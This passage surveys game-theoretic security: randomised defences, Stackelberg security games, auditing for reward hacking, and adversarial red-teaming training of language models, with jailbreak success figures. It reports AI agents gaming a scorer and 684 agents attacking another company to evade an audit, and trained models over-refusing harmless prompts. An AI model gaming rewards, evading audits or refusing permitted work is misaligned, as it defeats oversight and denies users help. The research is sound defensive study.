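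Even a mixture that works as intended protects less well against repeated attempts than against a single one. If a defence blocks each attempt independently with probability p, it blocks all N attempts with probability p^N. For p = 1/2 and N = 10, that is 1/1,024, so the defence fails at least once with probability 0.999. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of attempts fails at least once in 100 attempts with probability 0.63.

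*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage a randomised classifier gives an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so if it resists half of a batch of attacks at first, it still resists that half after ten rounds. A randomised classifier that resists each attempt half the time will by then have let nearly all of the attacks through at least once.

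The test used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. It compared this defence with a deterministic version that reuses the same noise every time. With repeated attack attempts, the randomised version was always less robust, even with the 100 copies per decision that the original defence used.

Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three defences and attacked both versions of each with full knowledge of how they worked. Two of the defences did about as well without randomness. The third adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it up. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise each time, 67 per cent with a single fixed noise pattern and 83 per cent when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. The researchers conclude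 that randomness isn't what makes these defences robust. That seems slightly too strong for the third defence, which lost about a quarter of its robustness with a single fixed pattern.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for the same conversion. The method draws the random numbers once, in advance, and for every input the classifier takes a majority vote over the predictions they produce.

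Retrying can also reveal how a defence works. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that returns misleading scores to mislead attackers who use a classifier's scores to guide their search. A randomised version would be easier to analyse, but an attacker could repeat a query until it saw both possible outputs, work out which was informative, and use that one to continue the search. The proposed defence is therefore deterministic.

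But fixing the draw doesn't help against an attacker who varies the input. If the developer with two filters tosses a coin once and keeps the result, an attacker who tries both attacks is certain to succeed by the second attempt. With a fresh toss each time, the attacker has a one in four chance of failing twice, but is still likely to succeed within a few attempts.

### When randomness still deters

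Random inspection works in the inspection game because the inspectee loses a lot if caught. Suppose an attacker gains G from success and loses F from each failure. If the defence blocks an attempt with probability p, attacking is unprofitable when pF is at least (1 − p)G, or equivalently when p is at least G/(G + F). The inspectee gains 1 or loses 9, so an inspection rate of 1/10 is enough. If it lost only 0.1 from a failure, the inspector would have to inspect 91 per cent of the time, and if it lost nothing, only certain inspection would deter it.

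Each retry has the same odds and stakes as the first attempt, so the deterrence threshold doesn't change with the number of attempts allowed. Retries do increase the damage from an attacker who isn't deterred, because that attacker will almost certainly get through eventually. A developer that wants to rely on randomness therefore has to penalize failed attempts, for example by closing accounts, and this works only if new accounts are hard to get.

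Some recent work values randomness for roughly this reason. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) splits a classifier into specialised sub-models and uses a random subset for each prediction. It claims that an attacker then needs more queries to find an input that works, which is useful if queries cost money or attract attention. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change what they submit to get a better decision, and identifies conditions under which the best randomised rule beats the best deterministic one. It also warns that regulation may limit randomised decisions in some areas.

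Another approach is to change the defence before attackers can use what they have learned. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies this to attackers who falsify the measurements a grid operator relies on. These attackers develop their attacks by probing a fixed detection model, so the defender keeps a pool of varied models and replaces the pool periodically. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) compares ways of choosing the next change to the grid. Detection rates fall as the attacker observes more, but they stay highest when the defender picks at random among the acceptable options rather than always taking the top-scoring one.

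A developer could rotate its filters in the same way, more easily than it could retrain a model. Attackers would then need an attack that works on the whole pool. Pinot and colleagues prove that, in their game, an attack designed to work against any classifier does less well than one tailored to a known classifier. But the difference may be small. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three classifiers that each kept about 87 per cent accuracy against attacks built for the other two. An attack on just one of them would reduce an even mixture of the three to about 58 per cent accuracy. Their attack, built for all three together, reduced it to 14.9 per cent.

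## How does a defender with limited resources choose what to commit to?

A developer with a few reviewers and dozens of kinds of dangerous request has to check some kinds lightly, and attackers will look for those gaps. Security games model this problem. The defender has more targets than its resources, such as guards or reviewers, can cover at once. It commits to a way of dividing those resources among the targets, and the attacker sees this and picks a target.

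Korzhyk and colleagues give each target four payoffs, one for the defender and one for the attacker if the target is attacked while covered, and one for each if it is attacked while uncovered. Covering a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the two sides' payoffs need not be exact opposites. A terrorist group may care about publicity or how much an attack costs to mount, and neither has to matter much to the police.

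The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether it is covered, so the defender's plan affects expected payoffs only through the probability that it covers each target. If a patrol covers targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. When the attacker picks a target with coverage probability c, each player's expected payoff is c times their payoff if the target is covered plus 1 − c times their payoff if it is uncovered.

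This saves a lot of work. There are more than 10^20 ways to place 20 guards at 100 targets, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them, but the payoffs depend only on the 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target.

### One linear program for each target

The best commitment is awkward to search for directly, because the defender's payoff jumps whenever a small change in coverage makes the attacker switch targets. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a way around this. The defender assumes a particular reply, finds the best commitment that makes this reply a best response, and then does the same for every other reply. In a security game, the steps are:

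1. Pick a target and suppose that the attacker will attack it.

2. Find the coverage that gives the defender the highest payoff from an attack on that target. The coverage has to be within the defender's resources, and the attacker must get at least as much from this target as from any other.

3. Repeat this for every target. If no possible coverage makes a target the attacker's best choice, drop it.

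4. Compare the results and commit to the coverage with the highest payoff.

Step 2 is a linear program, meaning the payoff and all the limits are weighted sums of the coverage probabilities. Standard software solves even large linear programs quickly. Because step 2 allows ties, the method finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It also works for any other finite two-player game, using one linear program for each of the follower's actions and replacing the coverage probabilities with the probabilities of the leader's actions.

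In that general form, the running time depends on the number of pure strategies. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, explain that this makes the method impractical for a defender with many resources, so researchers work with coverage probabilities instead. The calculation is easy if each resource covers one target. If one patrol covers three or more, the calculation may produce coverage probabilities that no roster can deliver. Finding the best commitment is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

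The problem is also hard when there are several types of attacker. An airport may face an organised group or a lone amateur with different aims, and the police have to commit to a single plan without knowing which will come. Each type picks its own best target, so the simplest method solves a linear program for every combination of choices. With eight targets, that means eight programs for one type of attacker, 32,768 (8^5) for five types, and more than a billion for ten. Better methods avoid listing every combination, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that this problem too is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation.

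### An example with two risk domains

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. A developer has one unit of reviewer time to split between two risk domains, A and B. An attack on a covered domain gives both sides a payoff of 0.

| Domain | Defender's loss if uncovered | Attacker's gain if uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 |

Let c be the coverage of A, so that B gets 1 − c. The attacker expects 6(1 − c) from A and 4c from B, and these are equal at c = 0.6.

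Attacking A is a best response for the attacker only if c is at most 0.6. The defender's expected loss is then 10(1 − c), which has a minimum of 4 at c = 0.6. Attacking B is a best response only if c is at least 0.6. The expected loss is then 4c, which has a minimum of 2.4, also at c = 0.6. The defender chooses the smaller loss, so it commits to coverage of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and expects to lose 2.4.

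| Coverage of A and B | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | A | 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | A | 5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, as leader | B | 2.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, in Nash equilibrium | A with probability 2/7, otherwise B | 2.86 |
| 1 and 0 | B | 4 |

Under Nash play, the defender uses the same coverage but loses about 2.86. The attacker has to choose A just often enough to keep some reviewers on it, much as the inspectee had to cheat occasionally in the inspection game. The attacker therefore chooses A with probability 2/7, so that covering either domain prevents the same expected loss (10 × 2/7 = 4 × 5/7).

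The defender should again leave a safety margin and set its coverage of A slightly above 0.6. At 0.61 the defender loses 2.44, but at 0.59 the attacker switches to A and the defender loses 4.1.

The figure of 0.6 depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If the defender lost 100 instead of 10 from an uncovered attack on A, its best commitment would still be 0.6 and 0.4, and its expected loss would still be 2.4. But covering A too little would lead to a much larger loss, such as 41 if it covered A at 0.59.

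Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if every resource can also cover just part of its usual set of targets, any best commitment for the defender makes the attacker's highest available payoff as low as possible. Such a commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, which is useful if attackers may not be able to observe it.

When each resource covers a single target, this coverage is simple to find. The defender starts with the target the attacker likes best and covers it until it is no more attractive than the next one. The defender then covers both, keeping them equally attractive, adds the next target when they reach its level, and continues until the resources run out. In the example, coverage of 1/3 makes A worth 4 to the attacker, the same as B. Splitting the remaining 2/3 between them lowers both to 2.4.

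Optimising coverage can reduce a defender's expected loss far more than spreading it evenly. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) describes software for problems in which one decision-maker anticipates another's best response. In a randomly generated security game, the optimised coverage reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80 per cent compared with uniform coverage. However, this result comes from a single game in which the defender knew the attacker's payoffs exactly.

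### Airports, flights and ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe their program, ARMOR, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. ARMOR randomises the vehicle checkpoints on roads into the airport and the police dog patrols in the terminals. It allows for several types of attacker, and the police can override its schedules.

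Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and followed a repeating sequence of locations, so an observer could work out where the next one would be. ARMOR moves checkpoints during the day and favors the more important targets. However, the police also received a larger budget and began running several checkpoints at once, so anyone who simply compared before and after would credit ARMOR with some of the benefit of the extra staff.

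These details come from *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), which collected the evidence on whether ARMOR worked. The evaluation was not independent, since two of the four researchers, Craig Western and Milind Tambe, had also worked on ARMOR, and the US Department of Homeland Security funded the research.

In a calculation within the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams on a uniformly random schedule. The calculation assumes that attackers have the payoffs that security experts estimated for them, and that they respond optimally.

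The team also tested how much the schedule depended on the estimates by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is probably a weak test, since the same change would make no difference in the two-domain example, where the best coverage depends on what the attacker wants. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary errors in the payoffs could change the schedule arbitrarily.

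Laboratory experiments provide better evidence, because real people chose the targets. They played a game about pirates guarding treasure and earned more money if they attacked successfully. Some saw the pirates' exact defence strategy, while others saw little or nothing of it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition, often by a lot. But volunteers in a laboratory game may not behave like terrorists.

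The evidence from the airport is thin. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints that month, and Taylor and colleagues give no comparable count from before ARMOR. Senior airport police officers said the system had made the airport safer, and a group of Israeli transport security experts judged it a key part of the airport's defences. None of the evaluations measured what ARMOR cost to deploy or how many attacks it deterred. The lack of data on deterrence is more serious because deterrence is a large part of the case for moving first, but it is very hard to count attacks that people decided not to attempt.

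The US Federal Air Marshal Service uses a related program, IRIS, to decide which flights carry armed marshals. Because each marshal's tour covers several flights, the best schedule is much harder to compute. The service reviewed IRIS internally before starting a trial in October 2009. The US Coast Guard uses another such program, PROTECT, to plan its patrols. PROTECT assumes that attackers are more likely to choose a better target but sometimes mistakenly choose a worse one.

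Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies from 2020. Tambe also co-wrote the paper. A saving that large would be a good reason to use these programs, but it would not show that attackers stayed away.

AI developers may be able to collect better evidence than the police could. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with credit card fraud, where attacks are so common that companies can compare defences on live data. Attempts to misuse a language model are probably closer to fraud in this respect.

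### The proposal for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to allocate scarce oversight during a language model's training, evaluation and deployment.

Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and some of these raters may be dishonest. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of this data can meaningfully change what a model says. A developer can't recheck every judgment, so it would commit to an auditing policy, and dishonest raters would decide what to corrupt in response. The developer is the leader because it sets the policy before raters submit their data, even though the audit itself happens afterwards.

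Raters won't know the whole policy, though they may learn whose work the developer tends to recheck. Kim and colleagues assume full knowledge as a precaution, since a policy that works against raters who know it will probably work against raters who know less. They concede that the payoffs are hard to estimate, because the developer would need to know how much each corrupted judgment harms the finished model. The data is also noisy, changes over time and may come from raters who collude. Collusion could be a serious problem, because a defender facing a coordinated team can do worse by moving first.

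When a defender evaluates a model, the targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are human experts and weaker language models. The defender solves the game to decide how much attention each domain gets, and the reviewers then red-team the model in their domains. Coding errors may be frequent but mild, while medical errors are rarer and more harmful.

Kim and colleagues list several difficulties:

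- The payoffs should reflect rare disasters and not just average error.
- Human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework describes both.
- Many tasks combine several steps or tools, so they don't divide neatly into separate targets.
- Developers have limited data on real attacks from which to learn what attackers will do.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) is a theoretical study of security games with risk-averse players. It uses a game built from data on where wild animals live.

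The timing of evaluation may be a bigger obstacle. An attacker at the airport has to act without knowing where the day's checkpoints are. But reviewers who test a model before its release finish before attackers arrive, and the attackers can then probe the model for what the reviewers missed. Suppose the developer in the two-domain example can review only one domain, and picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If attackers can tell which one it reviewed, they will attack the other, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. Reviewing A every time would reduce the loss to 4.

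Randomising makes more sense for checks made after the attacker has acted, such as audits of raters. The same reasoning applies to continuous monitoring after release, which Kim and colleagues also suggest as a use for their method.

They also use the attacker to represent uncertainty about where a model will fail when nobody is attacking it. But reviewing one domain doesn't cause accidental failures to move to another. If failures were equally likely in A and B whatever the developer did, covering only A would have an expected loss of 2 per failure, compared with 3.2 for the 0.6 and 0.4 split. A developer that treats accidents as a strategic opponent may therefore assign its reviewers to the wrong place.

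For deployment, the proposal is that a company running several models of different quality and cost decides which one handles each task, knowing that attackers will look for tasks it has given to a weaker model. Kim and colleagues concede that the calculation would have to run in real time, and that companies often don't know in advance where each model is weak. The range of possible tasks is also open-ended, so the payoffs could change quickly.

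The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments on AI systems. It doesn't estimate payoffs or solve a game for any of its three applications.

### Audits as incentives and as targets

Some later experiments bear on the auditing idea, although they don't test the proposal itself. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to pass an automatic check without doing the task properly. A weak check scores every answer, and the developer has the resources to send only some of the passing answers to a stronger check. The model produces a group of answers to each task, and the developer has to choose which groups to audit.

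Li and colleagues audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing answers. This reduced hacking to nearly zero in two coding environments. Random audits with the same budget and the same penalty for a caught hack did not, even though they used more of the strong checks.

This is good evidence that it matters which tasks a developer audits. But a model in training, unlike a dishonest rater, doesn't need to work out the auditing rule and plan around it, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward. An attacker who knew the rule could concentrate on tasks where most answers pass, since the developer would audit those last. Kim and colleagues argue for randomised or varied audits to prevent such evasion, and these experiments don't refute their argument.

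Audits can also provoke attacks. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated through a message board and 684 of them attacked another company, Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they believed the scorer might check how they had obtained the answers, and most of those who joined at the peak of the attack wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The scorer OpenAI was running did not check how answers were obtained.

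In Graber's model, agents attack only if they think the probability of an audit is above h/(h + r), where h is the risk they see in attacking and r measures how far attackers, alone and together, can alter the record the auditor will examine. If h and r are equal, agents attack only when they think an audit is more likely than not. If they can't alter the record at all, r is zero and the threshold is 1, so they never attack, even if they are certain of an audit.

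The model simplifies the incident, and Graber says that it can't explain the discoveries by a few leading agents that set off the attack. But it shows that the developer also has to protect the audit records, a target that is easy to leave out of a security game.

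## Who moves first when a language model is red-teamed?

A developer trains and releases a model before attackers write their prompts, so in one sense the developer moves first. But in any single exchange the attacker moves first, because the model receives the prompt before answering. Researchers who treat red-teaming as a game have used both orders of play, and the order affects what they can prove.

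### Policies, prompts and replies

A model's policy gives a probability distribution over responses for every prompt. A developer that fixes this policy before attackers choose their prompts is a leader, even though the model responds only after receiving a prompt. The developer also leads when it decides how much to spend on testing before release.

When the model answers a prompt it has read, the defender is a follower. If the model always gives the best response to that prompt, the defender is best-responding and hasn't committed to anything.

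The roles can change again within a conversation. A model's reply, such as a refusal, is a leader's move because the model can't take it back and the attacker can read it before writing another prompt. A single reply is a better commitment than the model's whole policy in that attackers see the reply directly, whereas they can only estimate the policy by probing.

A defender who best-responds to each prompt takes the prompt as given, while one who commits to a policy first also influences which prompts attackers send. The leader may therefore commit to a response that is worse for a particular prompt because it makes that prompt less worthwhile to send. In a zero-sum game, a defender who can randomise gains nothing from commitment, so the benefit of moving first depends on the payoffs.

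### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single language model as both attacker and defender. In each round, the model first rewrites a seed prompt as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

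A second model, the judge, decides whether the prompt and the response are each harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful responses, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for the outcome is the negative of the defender's. Half of the seeds are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

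The attacker writes first in each round, but the theory treats the two policies as chosen simultaneously and looks for a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues prove that in such an equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. Let an unsafe response give the defender −1 and a safe one 0 or more. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt.

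2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would give the defender −1. The attacker's equilibrium policy must do at least as well for the attacker, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is also −1.

3. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt. It was therefore not best-responding, and the two policies were not a Nash equilibrium.

The proof assumes that a refusal never scores below zero. The result also concerns safety as the judge measures it, so an unsafe response that the judge scores as safe doesn't count against the defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it.

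The game in the theorem is also simpler than the one Liu and colleagues train on. In training, both roles earn extra reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns some for keeping the seed's original intent. They interpret these extra rewards as approximate limits on which policies each role may use. On that reading, the theorem covers only attackers who stay within the limits.

A model can also achieve safety alone by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues found that an existing method, LLM-LAT, came close to producing such a model. After LLM-LAT training, Llama3.1-8B answered only 0.4 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, down from 92.4 per cent before.

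### A guarantee for every response

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exchange as a sequential game. The attacker sends a prompt, and the defender sees it and chooses its best response. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's response must be best for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The theorem assumes that every prompt has some response, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero, and it defines a response as safe if its reward isn't negative. In equilibrium, every response that the defender has any chance of giving is then safe, because a best-responding defender uses only the responses with the highest reward for that prompt, and that reward is at least zero.

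Wen and colleagues argue that this guarantee is stronger than the Self-RedTeam theorem, which they say guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a helpful, safe answer to some prompt scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. If the defender answers safely 60 per cent of the time and unsafely 40 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.2. An attacker with another prompt that holds the defender's average reward to 0 has no reason to switch to this one. The pair of policies can therefore be a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would sometimes answer this prompt unsafely.

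The criticism is correct only for prompts that the attacker never sends in equilibrium. For any prompt the attacker does send, a Nash equilibrium also requires the defender to best-respond, which rules out unsafe responses. The unsent prompts still matter because real attackers won't behave like the equilibrium attacker.

The stronger guarantee is nearly true by definition. The proof doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, and a defender that always gave the highest-scoring response would be safe in this sense even if it had no attackers. The hard part is training a model to do this. Wen and colleagues say that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for a language model, so they approximate it by alternately training the defender against a fixed attacker and the attacker against a fixed defender. A model that samples its words also gives almost every possible response some tiny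 probability, so it can't satisfy the theorem exactly.

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Before the game begins, Wen and colleagues train the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a prompt, and during the game it starts to combine them in ways the examples didn't show. Twenty tactics make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The attacker needs only one combination that works, so the defender has to withstand them all. The attacker has this advantage whoever moves first, although a defender that learns general patterns won't have to meet every combination in training.

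### Payoffs that are not opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming shouldn't be a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from any bad outcome for the defender, including when the model produces gibberish, so it learns to cause gibberish instead of finding real weaknesses.

The AdvGame method gives the attacker and defender different goals. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker does well if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A gibberish reply does neither, so the attacker has no reason to provoke one.

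The attacker and defender are separate models that train at the same time. The judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing than at scoring.

The game also penalizes each side for drifting from its starting model. Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a single Nash equilibrium if each side can choose its response to every input independently. The defender can work out its best policy one prompt at a time without knowing how often the attacker sends each prompt, and the attacker then best-responds to that policy. A neural network can't choose its responses independently, so training only approximates this ideal.

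Unlike MAGIC's, this equilibrium has no guarantee that covers every response, because the penalty leaves some probability on anything the starting model might have written. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the size of the penalty. AdvGame sets β to 0.1. If a safe response scores 1 higher than an unsafe one, training to the optimum multiplies the odds in its favour by e^10, or about 22,000, so unsafe responses become very rare.

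The equilibrium result also depends on the prompt revealing whether the request is harmful. In the mathematics, the defender's best response depends on the attacker's original request, its label (harmful or harmless) and the prompt, but the deployed model receives only the prompt. If attackers and harmless users can send identical text, the best response depends on what share of the senders are attackers, so the defender can't ignore what attackers do.

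### Leading within a conversation

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the defender the leader in every round of a conversation. The attacker opens with a prompt. In each round, the defender answers, refuses or redirects the conversation, and the attacker reads this reply before writing the next prompt.

The defender works backwards from the end of the conversation, judging each possible reply by what the attacker could achieve with the best follow-up. A redirection may be harmless in itself but give the attacker something to build on. A plain refusal is then better, which a defender that looked only at the current prompt would miss.

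The formal equilibrium assumes that the attacker always has a single best follow-up. This is unlikely, because a successful attack always gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and a failed attack gives both 0, so many follow-ups will tie. These ties don't affect the defender's payoff, because the game is zero-sum.

A more serious problem is that the defender faces no penalty for refusing, so it can secure its best possible payoff of 0 by refusing every prompt, including harmless ones. The game model is therefore useful for comparing two ways of avoiding an attack, but not for deciding when answering is worth the risk.

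Nobody can work backwards through every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu built an approximation called the Purple Agent. It simulates what an attacker might try next and stores prompts that succeeded, either in the simulation or in the real conversation. It then blocks new prompts close in meaning to these. The agent is partly a follower, since it learns from some attacks only after they have worked.

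Han and Zhu say the conversation has reached a local equilibrium when the current prompt fails and nearby prompts have a low average chance of success. But a best-responding attacker would choose the nearby prompt most likely to succeed. If one nearby prompt in a hundred works, the average chance of success is 0.01, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds.

In tests on DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 successes in 200 rounds without the Purple Agent and 39.4 with it. In 100 rounds, the Purple Agent reduced successes from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3, from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus and from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B.

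Han and Zhu don't report a refusal rate for harmless users, which would settle whether the defence interferes with ordinary use. They infer that it doesn't from the small number of blocked prompts, but that number comes from runs of an attacker searching for jailbreaks.

Other results suggest that conversations should be treated separately from single prompts. X-Teaming is an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam training reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 88 to 80 per cent. In a separate test of the same model, Wen and colleagues found that MAGIC reduced it from 94.9 to 85.4 per cent. Both methods did much better against single prompts.

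X-Teaming gets several tries at each request, which raises these figures, but even on individual attempts MAGIC reduced the success rate only from 50.7 to 43.0 per cent. A plausible explanation is that training on single exchanges teaches a model to respond well to the current prompt without accounting for how its reply will help the attacker write the next one.

### What training achieved

All three trained systems have results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts that look like attacks. The arrows show the change from the original model to the trained one.

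| Game | Order of play | Payoffs | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Judge in this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | Policies chosen simultaneously | Zero-sum | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | WildGuard |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Attacker, then defender | Zero-sum, apart from a format reward | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | Qwen3Guard |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Policies chosen simultaneously | General-sum | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | GPT-4o |

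The rows are not directly comparable, since even the original model's score varies from 69.6 to 86.4 per cent between tests. But both later teams also tested the released Self-RedTeam model. Attacks on it succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time in the MAGIC tests and 41.1 per cent in the AdvGame tests, and each newer method did better under the same judge.

The choice of judge can change the result a lot. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train MAGIC and to judge most of their tests. On undisguised requests from HarmBench, another standard test set, training reduced harmful responses from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent when Qwen3Guard was the judge, but only from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent when GPT-4o was. Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different judge, also scored lower under Qwen3Guard (4.7 per cent) than under GPT-4o (19.4 per cent), so the gap isn't simply a result of training MAGIC with Qwen3Guard.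 A success rate near zero may therefore partly reflect a lenient judge.

Fixed test prompts also understate what an attacker can do, since a real follower adapts to the model it faces. Paulus and colleagues ran three existing adaptive attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, and AdvGame reduced the attacks' success rates from 45–62 per cent to 7–25 per cent. The 25 per cent was for an attack that uses unreadable strings of text, which AdvGame doesn't train against. In tests by Wen and colleagues, MAGIC reduced the success rates of five adaptive attacks from 44–75 per cent to 11–55 per cent.

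The increase in refusals of harmless prompts depends on the model. With Llama3.1-8B, AdvGame reduced successful attacks on WildJailbreak from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. In Liu and colleagues' own tests of Llama3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam had a smaller effect on both measures. Successful attacks fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.4 to 93.6 per cent.

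It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from playing a game. Each team also trained a defender against attacks that didn't adapt:

- For Self-RedTeam with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 per cent after self-play.
- For AdvGame with Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16.6 per cent with a fixed attacker and 8.5 per cent with one that learned.
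- For MAGIC with Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed attacker produced the more secure model, with attacks succeeding 12.7 per cent of the time instead of 19.8. But that model answered only 81.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 94.5 per cent for full MAGIC.

So an adaptive attacker seems to help, though in MAGIC's case it mainly prevented unnecessary refusals. One reason may be that it uses more varied tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

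Other design choices mattered more in AdvGame. Replacing the judge's comparisons with separate scores raised the attack success rate from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent. Generating training examples with only the latest versions of the models, instead of a running average of past versions, raised it to 49.5 per cent. None of the three teams changed only the order of play, so we can't tell from their results whether the defender should lead.

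### Seeing the prompt but not the intent

These games leave little room for deterrence, because the attacker always has to send a prompt and loses no time or money when an attempt fails. The scoring also depends on a judge being able to tell from the text whether a request is harmful. But many real questions are dual-use, so harmless users and attackers may ask them in the same words. For such questions, committing to a policy can help in a way that a best response to each prompt can't.

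Suppose a chemistry student and a poisoner would ask the same question, and for every harmless user who asks it, there is one attacker who could. The defender gains 1 by answering a harmless user, loses 20 by answering an attacker, and gets 0 by refusing. The attacker loses 1 with each attempt and gains 4 from an answer.

Let a be the probability that the model answers and t the probability that the attacker tries. The defender expects a from the harmless user and −20at from the attacker, or a(1 − 20t) in total. The attacker expects 4a − 1 if it tries and 0 if it doesn't.

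If both sides choose simultaneously, both have to randomise, as in the inspection game. The attacker is indifferent when a is 1/4, and the defender when t is 1/20. The defender's expected payoff is then 0, the same as if it refused everyone.

Reading the prompt before responding doesn't help the defender, because attackers and harmless users send the same prompt. In equilibrium, one prompt in 21 comes from an attacker. If the defender answers all 21, it gains 20 from the harmless users and loses 20 to the attacker, for a net gain of zero.

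Now suppose the defender commits to answering a quarter of the time, and attackers know this. An attacker's expected payoff from trying is 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0, the same as from staying away. If the attacker then stays away, the defender gets 1/4 from the harmless user and loses nothing.

| Defender's policy | Does the attacker try? | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Yes | −19 |
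| Always refuse | No | 0 |
| Nash play, answering 25% of the time | 5% of the time | 0 |
| Commit to answering 20% of the time | No | 0.20 |
| Commit to answering 25% of the time | No, if it stays away when indifferent | 0.25 |
| Commit to answering 30% of the time | Yes | −5.7 |

Like the inspector, the defender acts at the same rate as under Nash play and gains because the other side stops misbehaving. It should again leave a safety margin. At a rate of 20 per cent, an attacker expects to lose 0.2 by trying, and the defender gives up only 0.05.

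Training the model to give the best response to each prompt would undo this commitment. Once attackers stay away, every question comes from a harmless user, so answering is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0. A defender in MAGIC's equilibrium would then always answer, and the attackers would come back. A judge that scores each prompt and response separately can't reward refusals for keeping attackers away, because the prompts they deter are never sent.

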